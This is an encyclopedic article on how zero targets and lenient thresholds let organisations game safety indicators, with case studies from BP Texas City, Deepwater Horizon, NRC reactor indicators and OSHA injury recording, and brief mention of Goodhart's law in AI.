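# Gaming of safety indicators with zero or lenient targets, in high-hazard industries and in AI

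## What safety indicators, targets and thresholds are, and how they lose their meaning

A safety indicator is a number that an organisation reports regularly as a sign of how well it controls its hazards. Nuclear plants report rapid reactor shutdowns, refineries report leaks and building firms report injuries. Regulators and company boards use the figures to decide where to look for problems and whom to reward. AI companies now publish similar numbers, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model answers.

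Gaming a safety indicator means improving the reported number without improving the safety it stands for. Zero targets and lenient thresholds both make a good number easy to reach while safety is weak. A zero target allows no events in the period, so it rewards people for not recording them. A lenient threshold is so far from normal performance that a plant can get clearly worse and still pass.

### Why industries count a substitute

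High-hazard industries need indicators because the accidents they most want to prevent almost never happen. Suppose a company runs ten plants, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a major accident in any year. The chance that it gets through ten years without one is about 90 per cent. If every plant were ten times more dangerous, the chance would still be about 37 per cent. Ten years without a major accident is therefore weak evidence of safety, and a manager who relied on the accident count would learn of the danger only when an accident happened. So companies count something more frequent and use it as an indicator of the risk of a major accident.

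In *Indicators of safety culture*, a study for the Swedish nuclear regulator, Reiman and Pietikainen (2010) argue that every indicator rests on a view of what makes a plant safe, even if nobody has written that view down. Anyone who takes a low number of shutdowns as proof that a plant is safe, for example, assumes that safety is the absence of mishaps. Reiman and Pietikainen compare this to judging a person's health by the absence of symptoms.

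A lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened, such as injuries or fires. A leading indicator describes the state of the safeguards meant to prevent harm, such as the share of pressure-relief valves tested on time. The same event can count as either, depending on how one thinks about safety. Reiman and Pietikainen point out that a near miss is a leading indicator for someone who thinks of safety mainly as reliable equipment, but a record of past performance for someone who looks at the whole organisation.

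The best-known lagging indicator is the recordable injury rate, which US employers calculate like this:

recordable injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

An injury is recordable if it meets the legal recording rule, which broadly means that it needed more than first aid or kept the worker from normal duties. The 200,000 is the number of hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year (40 hours a week for 50 weeks), so the rate is the number of injuries per hundred workers. If a refinery's staff worked 800,000 hours and suffered six recordable injuries, its rate is 6 × 200,000 ÷ 800,000 = 1.5. If a supervisor gets one of the six classified as first aid, the rate falls to 1.25 even though nothing at the refinery has changed. At a small site with 50,000 hours, one injury gives a rate of 4 and none gives 0, with no possible value in between.

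Nuclear operators also adjust for exposure. The 2008 indicator set of their world association, WANO, has eleven indicators, including the number of unplanned automatic scrams (rapid reactor shutdowns) per 7,000 hours of operation. The injury rate, however, covers only harm to workers. It does not measure process safety, which is the control of fires, explosions and releases. BP's Texas City refinery had a low injury rate shortly before it exploded in 2005.

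A target is the value that a company or regulator asks, pays or requires people to reach. A threshold is the value at which an indicator changes category and someone must respond, as when an indicator at a US nuclear plant moves from the regulator's Green band to White. Wahlström stresses in *Safety Performance Indicators for Nuclear Power Plants*, a 2002 workshop paper, that indicators have intended users who should act when a value falls below the norm. Inside a plant, the action is usually to investigate further.

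Wahlström mentions that such a norm can come from the plant's own past results, with some improvement added, or from the results of other organisations. Neither measures risk. Chakraborty and colleagues surveyed eleven nuclear organisations in eight countries in 2003. According to Reiman and Pietikainen's summary, they found thresholds based on past experience, with practically no calibration against the risk of an accident. A plant within its threshold resembles plants that have performed acceptably before, but this doesn't show how far it is from an accident.

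### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to controlling the money supply. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) describes the experience as "troublesome and at times unhappy". Other central banks had similar trouble. Each had targeted the measure of money that moved most steadily with national income, and so with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the measures the banks had targeted were the worst affected.

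At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes". In the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. The best-known version is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that a measure stops being a good one as soon as it is made a target. Her version is blunter than Goodhart's, which describes only a tendency. Goodhart also writes in the entry that authorities often want to show that they have met the targets they set, and may ignore manipulation they notice so that they can claim success. The same may be true of regulators.

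Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, came to a similar view from evaluating social programmes, arguably before Goodhart. He wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) distinguishes the two ideas, saying that Goodhart was describing a statistical relationship that breaks when the rules change, and Campbell people who exploit a measure. For safety, the second half of Campbell's law is more worrying, because when a site hides injuries, its figures are wrong and nobody investigates the hazards.

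*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which a metric and a goal can diverge. Its set-up resembles a safety threshold, in that a regulator cares about a goal G but sees only a metric M, and accepts every state in which M reaches some cut-off.

In the regressional variant, M equals G plus random noise, so selecting the highest scores selects for luck as well as quality. If a company singles out the site with the lowest injury rate among its fifty sites, that site's rate will usually rise the next year. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, treats this as the easiest variant to correct for, since a statistician can discount an extreme score in advance.

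In the extremal variant, which is harder to foresee, the pressure pushes M into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Among ordinary refineries, fewer reported leaks may well mean fewer actual leaks, but a refinery that reports none for five years may have stopped recording them.

In the causal variant, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the indicator and safety. Managers at well-run plants may often walk round the site, but ordering a badly run plant to double its walks raises the count without repairing a corroded pipe. The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own aims. For example, a contractor who stands to lose a bonus might ask the doctor to close a cut with adhesive strips instead of stitches, because strips count as first aid.

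Pressure to score well on an imperfect metric can still advance the underlying goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) models a metric M as G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between metric and goal. If G and ξ are both normally distributed and G varies more, the expected value of G keeps rising as the required M rises. For example, if G and ξ are independent, with variances of 3 and 1, each extra point of M at high values comes with about three quarters of a point of G on average. However, as the required M rises, the correlation between M and G among the cases that meet it shrinks towards zero, so the metric gets worse at ranking the best performers even as G improves.

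Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case with the opposite result. The discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are not so rare, and large discrepancies go with low values of G. As M rises, the expected value of G falls to its minimum. Small measurement errors resemble the bell-curve case. A site that can stop recording altogether, and has most reason to do so when its safety is poor, looks more like the heavy-tailed case. This is only an analogy, and they call for studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications.

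How much gaming to expect depends on its reward and its cost. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model people who know the formula that will score them and can alter their own data. If the cost of altering an item rises with the square of the alteration, each person shifts the item by β/c, where β is its weight in the score and c scales the cost. The distortion therefore doubles if the weight doubles and halves if c doubles.

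In this version everyone shifts by the same amount, so the scorer can subtract the shift and recover the true values. This correction doesn't work for injury counts when the target is zero. A count cannot go below zero, so once several sites have pushed theirs to zero, subtraction cannot recover their true ranking.

### Three forms of gaming

In the 2000s the British government ran England's health service through targets. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes them as "targets with an element of terror". Bevan and Hood took three forms of gaming from the history of Soviet production targets. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) summarises their findings.

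The ratchet effect occurs when this year's result sets next year's target, so managers hold back to keep the next target within reach. A wise Soviet director would therefore meet 105 per cent of the plan, but never 125 per cent. Similarly, a refinery manager who must cut leaks by a tenth every year has a reason to save some of the easy repairs for later.

The threshold effect is the crowding of results around a target. Plants that miss the target do just enough to meet it, and plants that do much better than the target have no reason to keep doing so. Under a limit of ten leaks a year, a plant that normally has two can let eight more happen before anyone questions it.

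Distortion of output means meeting a target by sacrificing something important that nobody measures. Some English hospitals cancelled planned operations to free staff for their emergency departments, which had a limit on waiting times. A plant does much the same if it takes fitters off urgent repairs to complete a list of inspections with due dates.

Official figures recorded 90 per cent of emergency patients as seen within four hours, but 69 per cent of patients surveyed said they had been. Faulty memory alone is unlikely to explain the 21-point gap, but the gap does not show what the hospitals did to produce it.

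### Slack, reclassification and falsification

An indicator can look better than the safety behind it for three reasons, and each calls for different evidence.

Honest slack occurs when a threshold is too loose even though every reported number is true. A limit of ten leaks may have been sensible when the typical plant had eight. If the typical plant now has two and the limit is still ten, it will miss most of the problems it once caught. Comparing the limit with the reported counts is enough to reveal the slack, and tightening the limit removes it.

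Reclassification means changing what people record or the category they record it under. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in queues of ambulances, and some put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. The contractor's adhesive strips are another example, since the log entry may comply with the letter of the rule.

The change can also be innocent. The Finnish nuclear regulator, STUK, warns that its accident-risk indicator may rise because analysts have extended the calculation to new kinds of event, even though the plant is no more dangerous than it was the year before. An auditor who suspects reclassification needs a second count that does not depend on the category, such as all visits to the site clinic.

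Falsification means recording an entry that is untrue by the indicator's own rule. Thomas and Uminsky give the example of teachers and principals in several US states who altered their pupils' test scores. Proving falsification requires comparing the record with an independent source. A suspiciously good result is a reason to look for such a source, but it isn't proof.

### Ten imaginary plants

The table shows ten hypothetical plants that each had between one and nine leaks last year. Every plant hides all its leaks under the zero target but counts them honestly under the lenient threshold, which allows up to ten. Real plants would respond less uniformly.

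| Plant | Leaks that happened | Reported under a zero target | Result under a limit of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | Pass |
| B | 1 | 0 | Pass |
| C | 2 | 0 | Pass |
| D | 2 | 0 | Pass |
| E | 3 | 0 | Pass |
| F | 4 | 0 | Pass |
| G | 5 | 0 | Pass |
| H | 6 | 0 | Pass |
| I | 8 | 0 | Pass |
| J | 9 | 0 | Pass |

Plant J had nine times as many leaks as plant A, but the last two columns have the same values for every plant, so they cannot correlate with leaks or anything else. An inspector with time for three visits who relied on those columns could do no better than choose plants at random, with a three in ten chance of visiting plant J. A limit of five leaks would have identified H, I and J as the plants to visit.

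When plants report a pass, their files still contain the true counts, and anyone who asks for them can rebuild the ranking or notice that plant J had only two leaks the year before. When they report zero instead, the files contain no true counts, so an auditor would have to reconstruct the leaks from repair orders or gas-detector logs, if the plants kept them. Identical results do not prove that anything is wrong, because ten plants with no leaks would produce the same entries in the last two columns.

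## Choosing what to measure: everyday injuries or control of the major hazard

The company in the ten-plant example at least asked about leaks, which can lead to fires and explosions. Many real companies have judged that danger by their injury rate instead. Most refinery injuries come from falls, cuts, strains and vehicles, whereas explosions come from corroded pipes, broken alarms and poorly trained operators.

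Suppose 98 of a refinery's 100 injuries in a year are slips, cuts and strains, and the other two are burns from leaking pipes. The next year, a safety campaign halves the 98 to 49, but the leaks double and cause four burns. The managers report their best year yet because the total has fallen from 100 to 53.

### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how they pumped flammable liquid into the tower for over three hours without letting any out. The level gauge covered only part of the bottom nine feet of the 170-foot tower, and it showed the level falling while the tower overfilled. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound. Liquid ran over the top, forced open the relief valves and shot out of a vent stack that neither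 BP nor the previous owner, Amoco, had connected to a flare. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 contract workers in and around nearby trailers and injured another 180 people.

Before the explosion, the site's recordable injury rate was a third of the industry average. In July 2004 its managers reported a "best ever" rate to the head of BP's refining and marketing business. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the refinery's head told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever". Three workers had died at the site in 2004. The official US injury rate excludes deaths. BP included them in its rate, but counted each death the same as any other recordable injury.

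After the accident, BP set up an independent panel, chaired by former US Secretary of State James Baker, to examine its five US refineries. The Baker panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) obtained counts of "losses of containment", which are escapes of material from the pipes and vessels that should hold it. Texas City reported 399 in 2002, 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004, a rise of 52 per cent in two years. Overdue equipment inspections rose from 1,641 in 2003 to 1,788 in 2004.

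Better reporting could account for some of the increase in leaks, but other evidence also suggests problems with the equipment. A furnace pipe ruptured in March 2004 and caused a $30 million fire. That year, Texas City ranked 79th out of 82 refineries in a national comparison of how much of the time their equipment was available to run.

According to the Chemical Safety Board, the liquid in the tower rose above the gauge's range in over three-quarters of the start-ups in the previous five years, and in nearly half of them it stayed there for more than an hour. The vent stack had released flammable material eight times. Staff investigated only two of those releases as safety incidents, and three do not appear in any BP database. Events like these don't change an injury rate unless someone is hurt.

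The injury rate influenced decisions. BP's vice-president for health and safety in refining said executives had considered intervening further at Texas City, but had not done so because injury rates had improved. The rate was the only safety measure in the site's bonus scheme for 2003–2004. The bonus formula had previously included the share of process safety action items (repairs and changes that earlier reviews had called for) that staff completed, but BP dropped this measure in 2003. The share fell from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in 2004, and the site's process safety manager said the decline began when the formula changed.

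After three accidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000, BP acknowledged to the British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), that occupational injury figures can "provide a false sense of security". In 2003 BP's central safety staff told a committee of the board that they would monitor losses of containment and overdue inspections, but the Baker panel found neither figure in the staff's 2004 report to the committee.

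The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, also relied on injury rates. After an explosion killed 23 people at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, in 1989, OSHA noted that the petrochemical industry had fewer accidents than the rest of manufacturing by the usual measures. It promised to consider the risk of catastrophe when choosing sites to inspect. Yet from 1995 until the Texas City explosion, federal inspectors made no planned comprehensive process safety inspections at oil refineries. Five years after that explosion, Johnson reported in *A 'significant and disturbing trend'* that trade associations were still citing low injury rates as evidence that refineries had become safer.

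Investigators looked at Texas City because it had exploded, so the case cannot show how often a low injury rate goes with poor process safety. The Baker panel reviewed more sites and found significant weaknesses at all five refineries, but it had no comparison group with high injury rates. The evidence shows that a low injury rate does not guarantee good process safety, but not that a low rate makes poor process safety more likely.

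A measure closer to the major hazard can also be inaccurate. BP told the panel that its Cherry Point refinery in Washington state had zero overdue inspections for 2002, but BP's own audit that year had found 207 items overdue for inspection there: 89 pressure safety valves, 37 tanks and 81 vessels. The refinery may have cleared the backlog by the end of the year, but the panel's consultants found more overdue inspections when they visited, and the panel questioned the data.

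### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

On 20 April 2010 oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig BP had hired from the drilling contractor Transocean. Eleven people died. Managers from both companies were visiting the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work.

The Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) reproduces BP's 2009 scorecard for the Gulf. The upper part is reassuring, with no deaths, no major incidents and no BP employee hurt badly enough to miss a day's work. Further down, the scorecard lists 26 losses of containment in BP's own operations, including 11 releases of flammable gas. The lines for overdue inspections, completed assessments of major accident risk and follow-up of those assessments have no numbers.

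The scorecard also did not track kicks, which are unplanned flows of oil or gas from the rock into a well. A blowout is a kick that the crew has failed to control. Transocean rigs working for BP had experienced several kicks. After one earlier kick, according to Process Engineering's *BP 'slipped and tripped' to Macondo disaster*, BP investigated and discussed the findings informally with Transocean, but Transocean apparently changed nothing.

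Transocean required everyone on the rig to fill in a card each day, describing safe or unsafe behaviour they had seen. The cards drew attention to personal safety, because people could easily notice a colleague without safety glasses but could not see gas entering the well far below the deck. Crew members also told the Chemical Safety Board that safety meetings dealt with the number of cards rather than their contents.

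BP managers' personal targets had a similar gap. They included injury rates, and the vice-president in charge of drilling had several cost-cutting goals but none for process safety.

Transocean assessed its safety performance mainly by recordable injuries and by a "total potential severity rate", which scored incidents by the harm they could have done. A Board investigator said in Insurance Journal's *Oil Firms, Regulators Miss Major Accident Indicators* (2012) that after the disaster the company gave itself a score of zero for injuries, but its score for potential severity still earned top managers a safety bonus. In its 2011 proxy statement to shareholders, Transocean called 2010 its best year ever for safety. After public criticism, the executives gave their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

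By its own measures, Transocean may have been right about 2010. It had more than a hundred rigs, and the average for a fleet that large can improve even in a year when one rig is destroyed. But if a measure of potential harm still produces a bonus after a blowout on this scale, it gives too little weight to the worst potential harm. The Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012) quotes a press statement in which the company said it was "gratified" that the Board had recognised its commitment to personal safety.

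Slides by Chemical Safety Board investigators list measures that would have suited the hazard better, including how promptly crews respond to kicks, how many changes they make to the plan during drilling, and what share of safety-critical tasks lack an up-to-date procedure. The investigators said such indicators might have revealed the weaknesses in advance.

### Whether minor accidents and deaths move together

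In 1931 the American insurance engineer Herbert Heinrich estimated that for every serious injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Many safety managers concluded that preventing the small events would also prevent deaths, but this follows only if both have the same causes.

Saloniemi and Oksanen tested the idea in *Accidents and fatal accidents* (1998), using figures from the Finnish construction industry for 1977 to 1991. Years with lower recorded accident rates tended to have higher death rates (a correlation of −0.82).

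The association is strong, but it is based on 15 yearly data points, and anything that changed steadily over the period could have produced it. Construction booms and slumps also affect who works on the sites, what they build and perhaps whether they report minor injuries. National figures cannot show whether the sites with the fewest accidents had the most deaths.

In *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Barnett and Wang measured the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight by a large US airline between 1990 and early 1996 would be killed. If an airline makes four million flights, and one crash kills everyone aboard and another kills half, that chance is 1.5 in four million.

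Airlines with more non-fatal incidents had, if anything, a slightly lower risk of death. But the correlations were weak, and there were so few airlines and fatal crashes that a single disaster could have changed the result. Encouraging pilots to report problems also puts more incidents on file, and may make an airline safer.

Yorio and Moore found the opposite in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018). In records from more than 25,000 US mining sites for 2000 to 2012, sites with more minor injuries were more likely to have a death. Their sample is far larger, and they compared sites rather than years. But many mining deaths involve one worker and a vehicle, a machine or a fall, so they have much in common with everyday mining injuries.

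None of these studies deals with explosions at process plants. The mining result suggests that minor events can be a useful guide when they share causes with the deaths, and the airline result suggests that willingness to report can hide or reverse the relationship between minor events and deaths. At a refinery, a small leak is a more plausible warning of an explosion than a sprained ankle, provided staff record the leak.

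### One pair of indicators for each safeguard

In 2006 HSE published the guide *Developing process safety indicators* (HSG254). Its users first work out how a major accident could happen at their site and which safeguards should prevent it. For each important safeguard, they write down what it should achieve and choose a lagging indicator that shows when it has failed. They then identify the tasks the safeguard depends on and choose a leading indicator that shows whether staff carry out those tasks. HSE calls this combination of lagging and leading indicators "dual assurance".

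One safeguard on the Texas City tower, for example, was the set of gauges and alarms that should have kept the liquid at a safe level. A lagging indicator could be the share of start-ups in which the liquid rose too high. A leading indicator could be the share of gauges and alarms that passed a test on schedule.

The two numbers are more useful together. If the tests are up to date but the liquid keeps rising too high, the tests may be checking the wrong thing, or operators may be overfilling the tower out of habit. If the tests are overdue but the level stays within limits, the site may have been lucky so far. Both numbers would have been poor at Texas City, where the liquid had gone above the gauge's range in most start-ups and managers knew before the last one that the gauge was faulty.

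Indicators chosen in this way suit the people who run a site, but they make it hard to compare sites. Sites can count even overdue inspections differently. The Baker panel found that BP's Toledo refinery counted each point where a pipe thickness measurement was overdue, while the Carson refinery counted whole piping systems, each with many such points. Toledo's 1,803 overdue items at the end of 2005 were therefore not comparable with Carson's 362.

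### Four tiers of events

After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board called for process safety indicators that the whole US industry could use. The American Petroleum Institute, an industry association, published its four-tier standard, Recommended Practice 754 (API RP 754), in 2010 and has revised it since.

| Tier | What the site counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Losses of containment with serious consequences, or above a large set quantity | A leak that causes an explosion |
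| 2 | Losses of containment with lesser consequences, or above a smaller set quantity | A moderate leak that hurts nobody |
| 3 | Challenges to the safety systems | Liquid in a tower rises above its safe limit |
| 4 | Weaknesses in operating discipline and management | Staff miss the deadline for a safety repair |

Suppose a joint in an outdoor pipe leaks 300 kilograms of propane in 40 minutes, and workers stop the leak before anyone is hurt. The site first checks the consequences, because a death, an injury that keeps a worker off work for a day, an official evacuation or a costly fire would put the leak in Tier 1 whatever its size. None of these happened, so the site classifies the leak by quantity. For a flammable gas released outdoors, the threshold is 500 kilograms within an hour for Tier 1 and 50 for Tier 2, so this is a Tier 2 event.

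If the leak had burned a contractor who then missed the next day's work, it would have counted as Tier 1. A leak of 30 kilograms with no consequences would have been too small for Tier 1 or Tier 2, but the site could have recorded it in Tier 3.

An injury counts under this standard only if a loss of containment caused it, so a fall from a ladder does not affect the result. By contrast, the Chemical Safety Board points out that BP's Gulf of Mexico scorecard had a single figure for injuries that made someone miss a day's work, whatever the cause.

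Companies use Tiers 1 and 2 mainly to compare themselves with others, and Tiers 3 and 4 to manage their own sites. They calculate the Tier 1 rate per 200,000 hours worked, as they do for injuries, which is a strange measure of exposure for equipment. A refinery with two Tier 1 events in four million hours has a rate of 0.1. If it hires painters who work another million hours, the rate falls to 0.08, although there are no fewer leaks.

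### Norway's offshore risk level

Tier 1 events are rare at any one site, so it is hard to tell from a single site's count whether its risk is changing. Norway's offshore regulator partly addresses this by combining events from the whole industry. Since about 2000 it has run a yearly project on the level of risk, known by its Norwegian initials, RNNP.

Companies report events that could have led to a major accident, such as gas leaks above 0.1 kilograms per second, kicks, damage to structures and ships on a collision course. Analysts weight each event by its potential to cause deaths and add up the weights. If a small leak had a weight of 1 and a serious kick a weight of 20, a year with ten small leaks would score 10. A year with two small leaks and one serious kick would score 22, despite having fewer events.

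The project also collects test results for safeguards, such as how often gas detectors and shutdown valves fail, and surveys offshore workers every two years. It tracks serious injuries with a separate indicator, so a drop in them cannot hide an increase in dangerous leaks.

The total depends heavily on the weights, which are partly a matter of judgement. One serious event can make it jump, so the regulator also looks at three-year averages. Because the total covers the whole industry, it does not show which platforms are dangerous.

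### Hopkins on leading and lagging indicators

HSG254 and the Baker panel both recommend combining leading and lagging indicators. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who has studied several major accidents, argued in *Thinking About Process Safety Indicators* (2007) that neither uses the terms consistently. The Baker panel, for example, classes failures of safety-critical instruments and alarms as a lagging indicator, whereas under HSG254 an instrument that fails a routine test can count towards a leading one.

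Hopkins thinks an indicator's label matters little. It should show how well the safeguards are working, and the events it counts should be frequent enough to give a meaningful rate. Texas City had 607 losses of containment in 2004, enough to follow a trend. BP's Carson refinery had 17 in 2005, so a change of three or four from one year to the next could easily have been chance. Managers at a site like Carson would learn more from frequent tests of its safeguards.

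The main reply is that timing matters to anyone who wants to prevent an accident. In *The safety measurement problem revisited* (2009), the Norwegian safety researcher Urban Kjellén defined a leading indicator as one that changes before the level of risk does. The Texas City refinery offers some support for this view. According to a BP analysis cited by the Chemical Safety Board, maintenance spending there fell by 41 per cent between 1992 and 1999, and those cuts left the refinery in poor condition. Someone who followed the spending could have foreseen trouble years before the leaks increased.

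But an early signal can also be ambiguous. Maintenance spending at Texas City rose by 33 per cent in 2003–2004, and much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns, though it might have looked like a recovery. To interpret the increase, a manager would have needed to ask Hopkins's more direct question of whether the equipment was working.

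## Defining what counts as an event, and how the definition is exploited

An indicator of whether the equipment works still needs a rule for what to count. Someone has to decide how quickly operators must react for an event to count as unplanned, how bad an injury must be to count, and which drills to include. The people who report the numbers know these rules and can sometimes choose whether an event counts.

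The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes its definitions and much of the debate about them. Since 2000, its Reactor Oversight Process has graded plants on inspection findings and on indicators that the plants report every quarter. Plants have a strong reason to stay in the Green band, because a White rating can bring extra inspections.

### The 72-hour rule

One indicator counts unplanned changes in reactor power. A plant that often has to cut power at short notice may have unreliable equipment or poor maintenance. Under the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), a change counts if it is larger than 20 per cent of full power and operators begin it less than 72 hours after discovering a problem. Scrams are counted under a separate indicator. The plant multiplies the number of changes in the last four quarters by 7,000 and divides by the hours the reactor ran,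 and a result above 6 is rated White.

Suppose a reactor has run for 7,000 hours with six such changes, so its indicator is still just Green. At 8 a.m. on Monday its operators find a leaking pump seal, and to repair it they must cut power to 70 per cent. If they start on Wednesday, this counts as the seventh change and the indicator turns White. If they wait until Thursday afternoon, it doesn't count, but the reactor will have run for three days with a leak its operators knew about.

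The time limit serves the sensible purpose of separating hurried responses from planned work. The industry explained the choice of three days in a paper attached to Spector's (2000) *Reactor Oversight Process Summary of Public Meeting Held on June 14, 2000*. It considered this a reasonable time to brief operators and maintenance crews, check for spare parts and schedule the work. A careful manager might therefore wait until Thursday for good reasons, and the plant's log would look the same as if the manager had waited to keep the event from counting.

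According to that paper, the NRC was worried that plants would try to keep running with a problem until the 72 hours were over. It asked the industry to consider counting every power change above 20 per cent and raising the threshold to compensate. In figures the industry collected from about half of US reactors for 1996 to 1998, boiling-water reactors averaged about 28 changes each and pressurised-water reactors, the other main US design, about 12. More than a third of the changes at boiling-water reactors were routine control rod adjustments, so a count of all changes would have reflected a reactor's design as much as its condition.

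The industry also wrote that there was "no firm evidence" of plants managing the indicator. It had an interest in saying so, but the regulator's later papers contain no such evidence either. The NRC's *Status of Previous Issues*, a review of its work in 2003, reported concerns that the 20 per cent and 72-hour rules could encourage unsafe operation. The staff were studying alternatives, but other work had delayed the study.

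In a 2011 survey, an anonymous NRC employee alleged that plants could make their indicators look good at the expense of timely maintenance. The NRC's *Consolidated Response to the 2011 Reactor Oversight Process External Survey* (2012) replied that the agency acts if a plant compromises safety by delaying maintenance to avoid a count, and asked for "real examples" of harm to maintenance. None of these papers documents a plant that waited out the 72 hours, so the manoeuvre remains a possibility.

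The delays between discovery and power reduction would be better evidence. If many reductions began 73 to 80 hours after discovery and very few began 60 to 71 hours after it, an auditor would have reason to ask why. The figures the industry presented in 2000 sorted power changes by cause, not by delay.

The industry also feared that the rule would lead plants to put off preventive maintenance that required a power cut at short notice.

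One defence is to make plants disclose events that they narrowly avoided counting. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, publishes the reporting guideline that plants follow. In a revision of the guideline, NEI (2013) told plants to add a public comment if they avoided an unplanned power change above 20 per cent only because of special permission from the regulator or a change to their operating limits.

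The NRC introduced another time limit in January 2025, in an indicator for emergency facilities and equipment. An outage counts if it prevents an important emergency function for more than 168 consecutive hours (seven days) and the plant has arranged no substitute. Even with no substitute, two six-day outages separated by a day when the equipment works therefore don't count, although a single eight-day outage would.

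### Events that arrive late

Most of these indicators cover a moving period, so the date on which a plant records an event also matters. A pressurised-water reactor turns White if it has more than five safety system failures in four quarters. Suppose it has had five, and the oldest drops out of the total at the end of March. Recording a sixth failure in March would turn the plant White, but recording it in April would keep the total at five.

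In the 2011 survey, an anonymous NRC employee alleged that two plants had repeatedly done something similar. When a plant disagrees with the regulator about whether an event counts, it can submit a formal query. The employee said the plants submitted theirs slowly, so that older events would drop out before the new ones went on the record. The NRC did not confirm the allegation, and replied that people could report specific cases through its procedure for allegations.

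Dating each event by when it was discovered removes most of the advantage of a long dispute. NEI applied this rule to every indicator except safety system failures, which plants dated by when they formally reported them.

### One cut hand

Whether US employers must record an injury depends on its severity. They must record injuries that cause death or loss of consciousness, need more than first aid, or keep someone from normal work, as well as certain serious diagnoses, such as a broken bone.

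The federal rule lists every treatment that counts as first aid, and any other treatment is medical treatment. The list includes cleaning a surface wound, tetanus injections, bandages and adhesive strips, but not stitches, staples or wound glue. Who treats the patient doesn't matter, so a surgeon who applies an adhesive strip has given first aid.

Suppose a fitter cuts her palm on a metal edge. The table shows how her employer would classify the injury in four versions of what happens next.

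| What happens after the cut | Recordable injury? | Day away from work? |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse closes it with strips, and she returns to her normal work | No | No |
| A doctor stitches it, and she returns to her normal work | Yes | No |
| A nurse closes it with strips, but the next day she can only do desk work | Yes | No |
| A doctor stitches it, and she stays at home the next day | Yes | Yes |

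The first two rows may describe the same cut. A doctor can have good medical reasons for choosing either strips or stitches, but a supervisor who accompanies the worker to the clinic and asks for strips is trying to keep the injury from being counted.

In the third row, the desk work makes the injury recordable because it keeps the fitter from her usual tasks. Under the rule, a task is usual if she does it at least once a week, so the classification can depend on how her supervisor describes her job. A restriction that lasts only for the rest of the day she was hurt does not count.

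Many companies also track the rate of injuries that make someone miss a day's work, and restricted work has a larger effect on this rate. If a company finds desk work for the fitter in the fourth row, her injury is still recordable but isn't counted in the missed-day rate.

Suppose a site has 20 recordable injuries in a year, and 12 of them cause days away from work. The next year it again has 20, but it offers desk work to nearly all the injured workers, and only two injuries cause days away. The rate of days-away injuries has fallen by 83 per cent, although just as many people were hurt. Some of them may have preferred to be at work, so the desk jobs are not necessarily a trick. But the fall is not evidence that the site has become less dangerous.

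The rule partly guards against manipulation. If a doctor recommends stitches or a day at home, the employer must record the case accordingly, even if the worker refuses the stitches or comes to work. A company that wants a milder entry therefore has to influence the doctor before the doctor gives any advice. An auditor could not detect this from the injury log, because an entry for wound-closure strips looks the same whether the cut was shallow or a supervisor talked the doctor out of stitches. The auditor would need the clinic's notes on the wound.

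Nuclear plants provide firmer evidence that a rule about severity can produce two different counts. A safety system failure counts if it prevented, or could have prevented, the system from doing its job. In its review of 2003, the NRC found that plants had reported 20 per cent fewer of these failures than its contractors had identified from the plants' own event reports. A plant's result therefore depended partly on who did the counting, though the gap does not prove gaming, because engineers can honestly disagree about what "could have" happened.

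### Extra drills and coached teams

One indicator measures how well nuclear plant staff perform in emergency drills. In each drill, staff have to classify the emergency, notify the authorities outside the plant and recommend how to protect the public. Each of these tasks counts as an opportunity, and the indicator is the percentage of opportunities over two years in which staff acted accurately and on time. It is Green at 90 per cent or above.

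A site with ten failures in 60 opportunities scores 83 per cent, which is White. If it holds more drills and has 60 further opportunities without a failure, its score rises to 92 per cent, which is Green, because the same ten failures are now divided by 120 opportunities.

Extra drills raise the percentage only if they go better than the earlier ones. If staff continue to fail one time in six, they will have 20 failures in 120 opportunities and still score 83 per cent. The percentage does not show whether an improvement came from staff learning from their mistakes or from the site choosing easier scenarios or its best people.

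Some NRC staff worried that extra drills would make the indicator less meaningful, and discussed limiting how many opportunities could count. The NRC decided against a limit because the indicator was meant to make site staff proficient, and practice does that. The indicator also gives a site a reason to hold more drills when its performance declines, which no regulation requires. This is a good argument as long as the drills are realistic. Even the NRC employee who complained in 2011 that plants managed their indicators thought this "may be fine" for emergency preparedness.

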